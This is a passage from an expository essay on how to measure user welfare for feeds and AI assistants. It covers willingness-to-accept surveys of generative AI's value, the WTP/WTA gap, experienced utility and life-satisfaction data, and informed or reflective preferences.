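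These experiments are too imprecise to guide small improvements. The researchers estimated that measuring Facebook's median to within $10 either way would take about 6,000 respondents. A company that surveyed 6,000 users of each of two versions could therefore easily miss a difference of $10 a month, a fifth of the product's value. The company could use WTA to check whether its product was worth having, but would struggle to choose between similar versions this way.

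### What people would need to give up AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI assistants. They recruited US adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and excluded anyone who had never used generative AI. After cleaning the data, they had 1,491 respondents from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

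Each respondent saw one offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500 to give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for a month, starting the next morning. The offer was hypothetical, so nobody was paid or had to stop using AI.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
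| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The surplus is the mean monthly WTA multiplied by the number of users and by 12. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the share of adults who use AI from a separate study. More than half of the $56 billion increase came from higher valuations, about a third from additional users, and the rest from the two changes acting together. For comparison, they cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on such tools in 2025.

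Nguyen reports that the surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. Between March and July, all the growth came from additional users, while the average valuation fell slightly. The average could have fallen without anyone valuing AI less than before, because new users may have valued it less than established users did.

Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high WTA. The median for regular users was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent users, after accounting for other differences. The median was about $9 higher for people who used AI for work. The number of AI products a person used made no significant difference.

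The question covered every AI tool, so we can learn little from the answers about any particular assistant. Someone who wants $100 to give up all AI tools might give up ChatGPT for a few dollars if she could easily switch to Gemini. To learn what its own assistant adds, a developer would have to ask about that assistant alone, and the answer would depend on how good its competitors were.

### The mean and the highest offer

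The mean for 2026 is more than ten times the median, and it depends heavily on where the researchers stopped counting. They fitted a logit curve, in which the log-odds of accepting an offer rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the offer. On this curve, the share of users who would refuse x dollars and keep their access is:

share keeping access = 1/(1 + (x/m)^b)

Here m is the median WTA, and b describes how quickly people start to accept as the offer rises. The mean WTA is the area under the curve, because each extra dollar of the offer adds to the mean in proportion to the share of people who would still refuse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the area up to $500, their highest offer. With m at $11.48, a b of about 0.41 reproduces their mean. As an illustration, the table uses this curve to estimate the mean they would have found with a different highest offer.

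| Counting stops at | Share who would still refuse | Median WTA | Mean WTA | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 24% | $11.48 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 | 18% | $11.48 | $125 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | 14% | $11.48 | $202 | $279 billion |

Raising the cap from $200 to $1,000 triples the estimated surplus without changing anyone's answer. Because b is below 1, the area under the curve grows without limit as the cap rises, so this curve has a finite mean only with a cap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative because 12% of respondents refused even $500. But the illustrative curve has 18% refusing $500, so it probably overstates how many people would refuse the highest offers.

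Careless answers affect the mean more than the median. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied Facebook in 2018, they reported only medians, because random answers bias any figure that adds up the whole demand curve. Someone who answers at random refuses half of all offers, however large, so with a $500 cap she counts as valuing AI at $250 a month. If a tenth of the AI respondents had done this, they would account for $25 of the $124.50 mean. The researchers did screen for bots and very fast responses, and fewer than 0.3% of respondents failed an attention check.

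The median is more robust than the mean, but multiplying it by the number of users would give only about $16 billion a year, which is not a valid total because it ignores how much the users who value AI most would lose. On the illustrative curve, the 29% of users who would refuse $100 account for about 93% of the mean. A company that tried to raise its mean WTA would therefore focus mainly on them, while one that tried to raise the median would focus on people who would give up every AI tool for about $11 a month.

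### Hypothetical offers

People may answer differently when they would really have to give something up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same survey about Facebook with and without real consequences. With real consequences, the median WTA was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. When the offer was hypothetical, people said they would leave Facebook for much less, with medians of $13.80 and $9.18.

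If the same were true of AI, the 2026 figures would be too low, and the real median could be three or four times higher. But Facebook's factor may not apply to AI, because people had used Facebook for years and might have known fairly well what they would miss, while many AI users have had much less time to find out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list tests with real choices as future work.

Their other reply is that the bias should matter less for changes over time, because it affects every survey. The Facebook data support this only weakly. The median fell by about a fifth when answers had real consequences and by about a third when they didn't, but the smaller fall was within the margin of error. The bias could also change as people come to depend on AI or learn how easily they could manage without it.

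Multiplying a monthly figure by 12 probably understates the annual surplus as well. Facebook users wanted 4.5 times as much to leave for a month as for a week, slightly more than the number of weeks in a month. A person can put off messages and tasks for a week but not for a year, so people may well need to be paid more than 12 times the monthly figure to go a year without AI.

### Why people would pay $5 but want $99

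Sunstein first compared WTP and WTA in April 2018, in a pilot survey of 439 Facebook users. The median WTP was $1 a month, and 46% said they would pay nothing, while the median WTA was $59. In his later national survey, Facebook users had a median WTP of $5 and a median WTA of $99. He found similar results for eight other platforms, with median WTPs of $5 to $10 and median WTAs of $88 to $100.

He writes that he knows of no area with such a large disparity, but the disparity is that large only when medians are compared. Among Facebook users, mean WTP was $17.58 and mean WTA was $95.54, a ratio of about 5. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites and found that mean WTA averaged about seven times mean WTP. Half of the experiments had ratios below 2.6, and one had a ratio of 113. By this comparison,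 Facebook's gap is wide but not unprecedented. In these studies, having people trade with real money did not significantly change the ratio, and methods that rewarded truthful answers increased it. Hypothetical questions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

Some people may answer $0 or $5 to protest the idea of paying for something that has always been free. Sunstein thinks this makes the low willingness to pay (WTP) a poor guide to welfare. In his own data, people who did not use Facebook also gave a median WTP of $5, although they could have used it for free and had chosen not to. He does not discuss this result, but it supports his view because it makes $5 look more like a small number given out of politeness than a valuation.

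The WTA answers have a similar problem. Sunstein (2023) suggests in *Deciding to Consume, 2* that a high WTA may itself be a form of protest that greatly overstates the effect on people's lives. His respondents' median was $100 for each of Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat, WhatsApp and X, whereas the laboratory students wanted about 250 times as much for WhatsApp as for Snapchat. Some of those students may hardly have used Snapchat, but the identical medians still suggest that many of Sunstein's respondents picked a round number. The AI surveys are probably less vulnerable to this because they used take-it-or-leave-it offers, which do not require respondents to think of a figure.

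Behavioural economists also point to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. In experiments with coffee mugs and lottery tickets, owners immediately wanted more to part with an item than other people would pay for it. The usual explanation is that losses hurt more than equal gains please. But in many of these experiments WTA is only about twice WTP. An effect of that size would turn a WTP of $5 into a WTA of $10, which leaves most of Facebook's gap unexplained.

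The two questions may also lead people to think about different things. Someone asked what she would pay for a good is likely to think about what else she could buy with the money. Sunstein argues that someone asked what she would accept to give it up may not think about what she could do with the payment. If so, people reminded of what $99 would buy might accept less. A developer could test this by listing a few purchases next to the offer.

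Economists who want to keep the standard theory can appeal to Hanemann's *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1991), which showed that the gap can be large when a good has few substitutes. If no other product lets a user reach the same group of friends, a modest payment may not make up for losing this one. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) reports that a substitute narrowed the gap, but a significant difference remained.

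Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, test Hanemann's explanation with a relation that the economist Robert Sugden derived. Suppose that a user takes $99 to give up Facebook, which leaves her exactly as well off as before. She could then buy Facebook back for $99 and be where she started. So with $99 of extra income her WTP would be $99, although without it her WTP was only $5. An extra $99 has raised her WTP by $94, or about 95 cents for each dollar. In general:

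increase in WTP per extra dollar of income ≈ 1 − WTP/WTA

Hardly anyone who got a $100 bonus would spend $95 of it on Facebook. Horowitz and McConnell found equally implausible results for other goods, with people spending an average of 86 cents of each extra dollar on the good. Studies that measured the effect of income directly found that a 1% rise in income raised willingness to pay by about 1% at most. A 1% rise would have to raise it by 80% or more to explain the gaps between what people would pay and what they would need to be paid. A lack of substitutes may contribute to Facebook's gap, but within the standard theory it cannot explain all of it.

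Sunstein also suggests that social media may be a "wasting time good", something people choose to use but on reflection consider worth little or nothing. This would explain why they will pay so little for it. By itself, however, it would also predict a low WTA, since a person who thinks her evenings on the app are wasted should accept little money to give them up. Something else, such as habit or the fear of being left out, must keep her WTA high. Even people who had just spent a month without Facebook wanted about $86 to stay away for another.

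Each of these explanations can account for part of the gap, but none makes either figure a precise measure of value. The evidence is a better guide to which products people would miss most than to what those products are worth in dollars. The AI surveys asked only for WTA. If the mean WTP for AI were below its mean WTA by the same proportion as for Facebook, the surplus of $172 billion would shrink to about $32 billion. That is still more than twice the estimate of what consumers worldwide spent on AI in 2025. The evidence that users gain more than they pay is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain.

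A high WTA also doesn't show that a product is harmless. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their figures leave out harm to other people and health damage that users don't fully appreciate. The figures can reflect lock-in too, so a company could raise its users' WTA by making its product harder to leave.

### The weight of rich users

Money also means less to people who have more of it. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, if a person with an income of $25,000 would accept $20 for some loss, a person with an income of $150,000 would want $120 for an equally bad one. An economist who adds up their answers counts the richer person's loss as six times as large.

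People's answers about AI depend less on income than this suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were somewhat more likely to refuse an offer, but the difference was no longer significant after they accounted for how people used AI. Households earning $100,000 to $150,000 valued Facebook less than low-income households did, while those earning more than $150,000 valued it more.

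A defender of WTA can therefore say that rich users do not dominate the totals, though two people who name the same price may lose different amounts of welfare. If both people in the example want $50 to give up AI, then on the same assumption the poorer one would lose six times as much welfare, and a total in dollars would not show how much more AI does for her. Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's dollars, but they have to choose the weights themselves, because the prices people name don't determine them.

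An AI that only chooses between options for one user avoids most of this problem, because all the dollar amounts it compares are hers. The problem returns when a developer decides which version to release to everyone. Suppose one version is worth $300 a month more to a rich user, and the other is worth $20 a month more to each of ten poorer users. A developer that adds up the dollars will release the first version, because $300 is more than $200, even though ten of the eleven users prefer the second.

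## The case for how people say their lives are going

The main argument for relying on life-satisfaction surveys is that people can answer them after living with the results of their choices, for example a month later. When a user taps a video or names the price at which she would give up an app, she is still predicting how the result will feel. Rich and poor users also answer on the same scale from 0 to 10, so a rich user's answer doesn't count for more because she has more money.

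### Experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two things that economists have called utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, which economists infer from what she does or would pay. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in 1789. The paper gives the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters, so judging by his choices, they are equally good for him.

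People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 participants held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. 69% chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman and colleagues explain that people remember an episode by roughly averaging its most intense moment and its end, and take little account of how long it lasted. Among colonoscopy patients, ratings of total pain correlated 0.67 with this peak-end average and only 0.03 with the length of the procedure.

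Their own measure adds up how a person feels from moment to moment:

total experienced utility = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is how good a user feels at time t, with zero for a neutral moment. Suppose one feed gives her 50 minutes at +1 and then 10 minutes at +4, while another gives her a steady +2 for the hour. The first adds up to 90 and the second to 120. But the peak-end average is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, so she will probably remember the first more fondly and go back to it. Her answer to a survey about the hour the next morning could be wrong in the same way.

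People also make mistakes when they predict their own feelings. In two experiments, participants could not predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated consumption. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, argue that people underestimate how far they will get used to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. Someone naming a price for giving up an app may therefore set it too high, because she is thinking about the app and may underestimate how far she would get used to not having it.

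The analysis by Kahneman and colleagues applies only where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that experience is what counts. The economist Richard Layard goes further in *Happiness* (2005). He argues that we can explain why health or freedom matters by pointing to how people feel without it, but we can give no further reason why feeling good matters. He concludes that happiness is the ultimate goal and that governments should aim at it.

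Recent evidence suggests that people forecast their reactions to familiar goods quite well. MovieLens, a film recommendation site, asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 551 of these forecasts with the members' later ratings. The correlation was 0.69, against 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. These members were practiced at rating films and had chosen to watch the ones they rated. The case for asking people afterwards is stronger for outcomes that they have rarely experienced or that build up slowly, such as the effects of a year of daily conversations with a chatbot.

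### Evidence that the answers mean something

A single life-satisfaction question is quick to ask, but many researchers combine several questions into an index. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes an index for chatbot users that averages six items: life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging, with scores for the negative items reversed. The index had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, of 0.88. People who scored well on one item therefore tended to score well on the others, but the items could all share the same bias.

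Experience sampling comes closest to Kahneman and colleagues' moment-by-moment measure. A phone prompts people several times a day to record how they feel right then. The day reconstruction method is less intrusive, because people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each.

We can check all these answers against other people's judgements and later behaviour. In the colonoscopy study, doctors' ratings of a patient's overall discomfort had a correlation of 0.67 with the patient's own. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed people in three countries over several decades and found that those who gave low scores were later more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods. The likelihood changed by a fairly similar amount with each step on the scale.

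However, the answers are noisy. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, asked 229 women the same life-satisfaction question twice, two weeks apart, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.59. Few of their lives can have changed much in that time. This noise averages out across thousands of people, but it is a serious problem for a system learning about one person.

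### What people give happiness up for

If people always chose whatever they expected to make them happiest, developers could use wellbeing reports to learn what people would choose if they predicted their happiness correctly. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption on 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a representative US telephone survey and 633 Cornell students. They asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. One pair of options was a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six.

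Across the 13 scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The table shows some of the results, leaving out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Options | Who answered | Expected the first to make them happier but chose the second | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Students | 3% | 2% |
| More sleep or more income | Patients | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Students | 23% | 1% |
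| Visiting family or saving the airfare | Students | 12% | 5% |
| A more sociable college or a more selective one | Students | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | Students | 35% | 3% |

In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people chose the money more often than they expected it to make them happier. If the disagreements were just careless answers, the last two columns would be about equal, as they are for fruit.

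The students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life. With the other aspects held constant, a one-point rise in expected happiness on a seven-point scale went with a 0.46-point rise on a six-point scale of choice. The corresponding rise was 0.12 points for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness was therefore by far the best single predictor of choice, but people would trade some of it for other things.

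Few of the students thought these trades were mistakes, though someone who trusts experience over choice could call them that. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any such choices they had made, 7% said they were mistakes and 23% thought they would regret them. The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person about both choice and experience seems to have exaggerated the gap between the two. When separate groups answered, the average difference fell by about a third.

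The fruit result is reassuring for a feed. Choosing the next video has few consequences beyond how it feels, so a system that aimed at users' feelings would rarely override anything else they cared about. But an assistant that aimed at someone's happiness when helping her choose a career might steer her away from the job she would choose if she clearly understood what she would give up for it. Life satisfaction would be a somewhat safer aim than mood for such a decision, because among the Denver patients 11% of answers about life satisfaction conflicted with choice, compared with 17% of answers about happiness. Kahneman later gave up on happiness, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*.

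### Whether the numbers can be compared

Two people who are equally satisfied with their lives may rate them differently, one a 7 and the other an 8. This matters little in a randomized experiment, because people with different habits of answering end up in both groups in similar numbers. Comparing one user's ratings over time also avoids the problem, as long as she keeps using the scale in the same way.

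Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, raise a problem that would remain even if everyone used the scale identically. Answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" come in an order, but nobody knows the distances between them. Suppose feed A leaves all its users pretty happy, while feed B leaves 55% very happy and 45% not too happy. If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, feed B has the higher average, 2.1 to 2. If "pretty happy" counts as 2.5 instead, feed A has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.1. Bond and Lang argue that, in large samples, some stretching of the scale can almost always reverse a comparison of averages. They found that the conditions for ruling out such a reversal were not met in nine prominent areas of happiness research.

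In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply that most reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it roughly evenly. The near-linear link between people's scores and their later decisions to leave jobs and partners supports this. A developer can also look at the full spread of answers before averaging them. However the scale is spaced, the developer in the example still has to decide whether making 55% of users happier justifies making 45% unhappier.

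### Adaptation, the experience machine and paternalism

The economist Amartya Sen objected that people in lasting hardship may learn to expect little and report that they are content. A user who is used to having no friends might rate her life at 7, and an assistant that relied on her answer would find nothing to improve. Defenders reply that people often really do adapt. Most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable, and in such cases people's own reports are more accurate than outsiders' assumptions. This is a good answer if welfare depends on how life feels, but not if friendship is good for the user whether or not she misses it.

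Robert Nozick's experience machine poses a harder problem for hedonists, because many people say they would refuse its lifetime of illusions even though they would feel wonderful. Hedonists can reply that this choice rests on a forecast of an unfamiliar life, and they already distrust choices made that way. People may also refuse because they dislike giving up the life they have. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about the life outside wanted to stay.

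These replies weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't explain why the students would give up some happiness for a sense of purpose in ordinary decisions. The argument also matters in practice for companion chatbots. A system tuned to a user's mood would score simulated affection the same as a friend's if it felt the same. Life satisfaction offers some protection, because a user who realized that nobody was there might judge her life more harshly, but her score wouldn't change if she never thought about it.

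One objection is that it is paternalistic for a company to override people's choices because their survey answers suggest something else would feel better. Kahneman and colleagues say they do not mean to support paternalism. They reject only one argument against it, that people generally know what is good for them. They think there are sounder reasons for leaving people alone, such as the value of freedom and the risk that those in power will abuse it. Both reasons apply to a company that can adjust what hundreds of millions of people see. Gabriel and colleagues suggest a more modest aim for AI assistants, which is to avoid harming the user's wellbeing. They take no position on whether an assistant should also try to raise everyone's wellbeing above a baseline. A company with that aim could withdraw a version of its assistant that made people feel worse, without using their moods to decide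 what each of them should see.

### Why one user's answers say so little

A company that accepted all these replies would still struggle to personalize a system with wellbeing reports. The number of people that an experiment needs in each of two groups is:

people per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations (SD). The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, about what experiments find when people leave Facebook for several weeks, takes about 4,400 people in each group. A single design choice, such as showing fewer posts from strangers, would probably have a smaller effect than removing the whole product. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 17,400 people in each group.

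A developer with only one user could switch her back and forth between two versions and ask how she was each time. Her answers would vary less than those of different people, since a correlation of 0.59 between repeated answers means about 41% of the variance is noise. She would still need to give 15.7 × 0.41/0.06², or about 1,800, answers for each version. At one answer a day, testing both versions would take nearly ten years.

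Developers can shorten this by pooling answers from many people. If every user tries both versions and answers once after each, about 1,800 users are enough, instead of 8,800 split between two groups. This works only if the effect appears quickly and stops when the version changes, which is unlikely for anything that changes as slowly as loneliness. It also measures only the average effect, while personalization depends on knowing who differs from the average. An experiment with separate groups needs about 8,700 people in each of four groups to detect a difference of 0.06 SD between the effects on two kinds of user, such as teenagers and pensioners.

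A system can also start from the average for similar users and move towards a user's own results as she provides more of them:

estimate for her = w × her own result + (1 − w) × the average for similar users

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the true effect varies among similar users, and s is the margin of error in her own result. If τ is 0.1 SD and she answers four times for each version, w is about 0.05, so her own answers hardly count. With 30 answers for each, w is about 0.27. Models of this general kind have done well at predicting stress. *Learning Longitudinal Stress Dynamics from Irregular Self-Reports via Time Embeddings* (2025) cites earlier work in which a personalized model scored 39.4% higher on a standard measure of accuracy than one that treated everyone alike.

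All of these methods need people to answer, and most people don't. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts on its homepage. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low participation in a news recommender's weekly surveys, even after its developers cut them to one question per topic. The people who do answer may also differ from the rest, and someone having a bad month may be especially likely to ignore a survey about it.

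### Predicting what people would report

Most people never give these reports, so developers have tried to predict them. For *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) collected about 61,000 short silent videos and asked around 13 people per video which of 27 emotions it evoked. For another set of nearly 27,000 videos, people ranked which were more pleasant. The researchers trained video models to predict both responses, hoping that recommenders could one day use such predictions instead of watch time. They advised against deploying systems based on their data, because the annotators did not represent all cultures and the responses did not describe any particular individual.

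By 2026, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou was using a related idea. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) cites experienced utility as the basis for a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views, after at least seven seconds or half the video, and fewer than 2% of users who see it respond, so the company gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. A user who watched 200 videos a day would answer less than once every 50 days on average.

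With so few answers, ordinary training would let clicks and watch time drown them out. Li and colleagues train the system to reduce a sum of three errors:

total error = behaviour error + λ₁ × answer error + λ₂ × agreement error

The first term trains the main ranking on what users do. The second trains a separate part of the network on their answers, and the third pulls the main ranking towards that part. The λs set how much the answers count. In a week-long test on about 5% of traffic, "satisfied" responses rose by 0.9% in one part of the service and 0.5% in another, while "dissatisfied" responses fell by 0.7% and 1.1%.

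Watch time also rose by about 0.5%, so the test doesn't show what the system would do if satisfaction and engagement conflicted. The question is also much narrower than wellbeing, since a user may be satisfied with a video even though she meant to go to bed an hour ago.

Asking users later would capture more of what matters, but it makes it harder to tell which of the system's actions helped. If a user reports a better month, any of several hundred conversations might have contributed, or none. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for wellbeing, warns that feedback gets sparser and noisier as the delay grows, and that training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

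One way to avoid waiting for the later report is to simulate it. *RLHS* (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given after seeing a simulated outcome of each purchase, and another on immediate ratings. Human participants then talked to an assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated it before and after learning the consequences. The assistant trained on immediate ratings scored slightly higher at first, but the other scored higher once people knew the consequences. A shopping mistake is discovered quickly and has an obvious cause, so this was an easier test than one involving a user's mood over a year.

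Language models can also predict wellbeing directly from facts about a person. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports that four models' predictions for 64,000 people in 64 countries were less accurate in some places than in others. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six newer models the profiles of 93,901 survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. All six correctly predicted that satisfaction rises with income on average. But among people with similar incomes, the standard deviation was about 2.2 points for real answers and 0.9 to 1.6 points for the predictions.

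Some narrowing of the predictions is normal, because a sensible guess from incomplete information stays close to the average, but it is still a serious limitation for personalization. The models can roughly estimate how people of a certain kind are doing, but they may miss the users a caring assistant would most need to notice, whose lives are going much worse than their circumstances suggest.

The film forecasts suggest that asking people is also useful. When Chen and colleagues added members' own forecasts to all the information the recommenders already had, the average squared error fell by 26%. A member's earlier forecasts about other films could not replace a forecast about the current film, so a system would have to keep asking. For old films with many ratings, the recommenders did at least as well as the members, so a system could skip the question.

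## The case for what people want on reflection

The hypothetical user scrolls for an hour on weekday evenings, says on a quiet Sunday that she wants to limit it to twenty minutes, and feels slightly better after a month without the app. Defenders of reflective preference think the feed should give her what she would endorse if she were calm and knew the relevant facts, and that neither her scrolling nor her mood should be decisive.

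This view lets her be wrong in the moment, which a target based on engagement doesn't. It also lets her give up some happiness for something she values more, as many of the Cornell students said they would. But nobody can observe what she would want under ideal conditions, so a developer has to infer it or ask her in conditions that come close.

### Informed desires

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which appear in what he does and says, from his informed preferences, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. His informed preference is for A, and Harsanyi thinks welfare economics and ethics should count the informed preference. Ron already wants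 to get well, so a doctor who persuades him to take A does not impose a goal on him.

A user who scrolls past midnight usually knows she will be tired tomorrow. She is more like the drug addict whom Harsanyi also discusses than like someone who lacks information. If the addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and shows that he means it by seeking medical help, quitting is his informed preference even on days he gives in. If he decides just as carefully to keep using it, Harsanyi accepts that too. He mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. An assistant that aimed only to keep Freud comfortable would have urged him to take them.

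Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences. These include compulsions, such as washing one's hands dozens of times a day, and tastes people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. A user who says in a survey that she wants more science documentaries may be describing the person she would like to be. Her answer could be further from what she really wants than her clicks are, even though it sounds more reflective.

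A fully informed version of the user might also be a very different person. She would know the pleasure of proving difficult theorems and might want to spend her evenings on them, but they might not be good for the actual user, who stopped studying mathematics at sixteen. The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self, as she is, to want. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

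In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that the informed self cannot want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so an account like Railton's has to specify how she could rationally acquire the desires her informed self wants her to have. Suppose an assistant correctly predicts that a user would love singing in a choir. Filling her feed with choirs until she wanted to join one would produce the desire without giving her a reason for it, whereas telling her about a nearby rehearsal would let her go and find out for herself whether she enjoys it.

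One risk of Railton's theory is that a company with enough data could use it to claim to know a user's good better than she does. Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton treats a person's good as a natural fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The user could therefore be wrong about her own good. Harsanyi leaves less room for the company's claim, because he thinks we can learn an addict's true interests only from the addict's own considered judgement.

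Developers could bring existing surveys somewhat closer to Harsanyi's ideal. He shows that his theory is equivalent to one based on how satisfied a person would be with her life if she knew the facts and her actual preferences matched her informed ones. A company could show a user how she spent her time in the app last month before asking how satisfied she was with that time. She would still be far from fully informed, but she would not have to rely on her memory of the month.

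### When choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without imagining an ideal self at all. They start from the choices people actually make and follow them wherever they agree. Each choice takes place in a setting, which consists of the available options and the circumstances, such as the time of day, the wording or the default. Their test is:

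x is better than y if, in every setting that counts for welfare and offers both, she never chooses y.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that these verdicts never form a cycle, so if x beats y and y beats z, then z cannot beat x. They also prove that any criterion that yields more verdicts must overrule some choice that counts.

Suppose that the invented user makes three choices about her app.

| Setting | Options | Her choice |
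|---|---|---|
| In bed at 11 pm, with the feed open | An hour, 20 minutes or no app | An hour |
| A researcher offers her $50 to leave for a month | An hour a day as usual, or no app and $50 | An hour a day |
| Sunday afternoon, in the settings menu | An hour, 20 minutes or no app | A limit of 20 minutes |

She never chooses to go without the app, even for $50, so by this test both 20 minutes and an hour are better for her than no app. But when she is in bed she chooses an hour over 20 minutes, and on Sunday she chooses 20 minutes over an hour, so the test doesn't rank one above the other. The $50 offer can't settle which is better because it doesn't include the 20-minute option. A developer who relied on this test would know to let her keep the app but wouldn't know how much time on it to give her.

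How much the app is worth to her is just as uncertain. She refuses $50 to give it up, but she would also refuse to pay $50 to keep it. If we ignore the small effect of $50 on her wealth, these choices between the app and $50 conflict. The test shows only that a month of the app is worth between the $5 she would pay to keep it and the $100 she would accept to give it up.

Data from an extra setting can remove a verdict between two options but can never add one. If she deletes the app one morning in January and reinstalls it two days later, she has chosen to have no app, and the verdict in favour of keeping it disappears. When a feed records thousands of choices for each user, the record will almost always contain an exception. A developer could replace "never" with "hardly ever", but would then be overruling some of the user's choices and would need a reason for the cut-off.

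The test ranks more options when someone excludes a setting. Excluding the late-night choice ranks 20 minutes above an hour, while excluding the Sunday choice reverses the ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues in effect exclude the late-night choice by assumption in their model of impulse and reflection. Bernheim and Rangel point out that people could argue for excluding either kind of choice, because a person choosing in advance is safe from temptation but may also fail to appreciate how good the reward will be. For example, on Sunday the user may have forgotten how much she needs to unwind after work.

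Asking her which of her choices should count doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is another choice, made at a particular time and in a particular setting. If she answers on a Sunday, she is again judging from a distance. We would need a further reason to give her answer priority, and if we looked for that reason in another choice about which choices should have priority, we would face the same problem again.

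Bernheim and Rangel would rather rule out a setting when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is Americans in Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. A choice could be suspect because of failures of attention, memory or forecasting, or because cues disrupted an addict's expectations of reward. For a feed, a developer could ask users how long they had been scrolling. If the invented user guessed twenty minutes when she had been there for an hour, the developer would have a reason to discount her late-night choice. If she guessed correctly, the developer would need another reason to discount it.

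They also consider counting only decisions that settle a matter at once, not those that people make in stages. An hour of scrolling is a hundred small decisions to watch one more video, while a time limit is a single decision. This rule would favour the limit, unless she also chose a full hour when the app asked her at 11 pm how long she wanted to stay. That question would be easy to ask and would help distinguish a user who drifts into an hour of scrolling from one who wants it.

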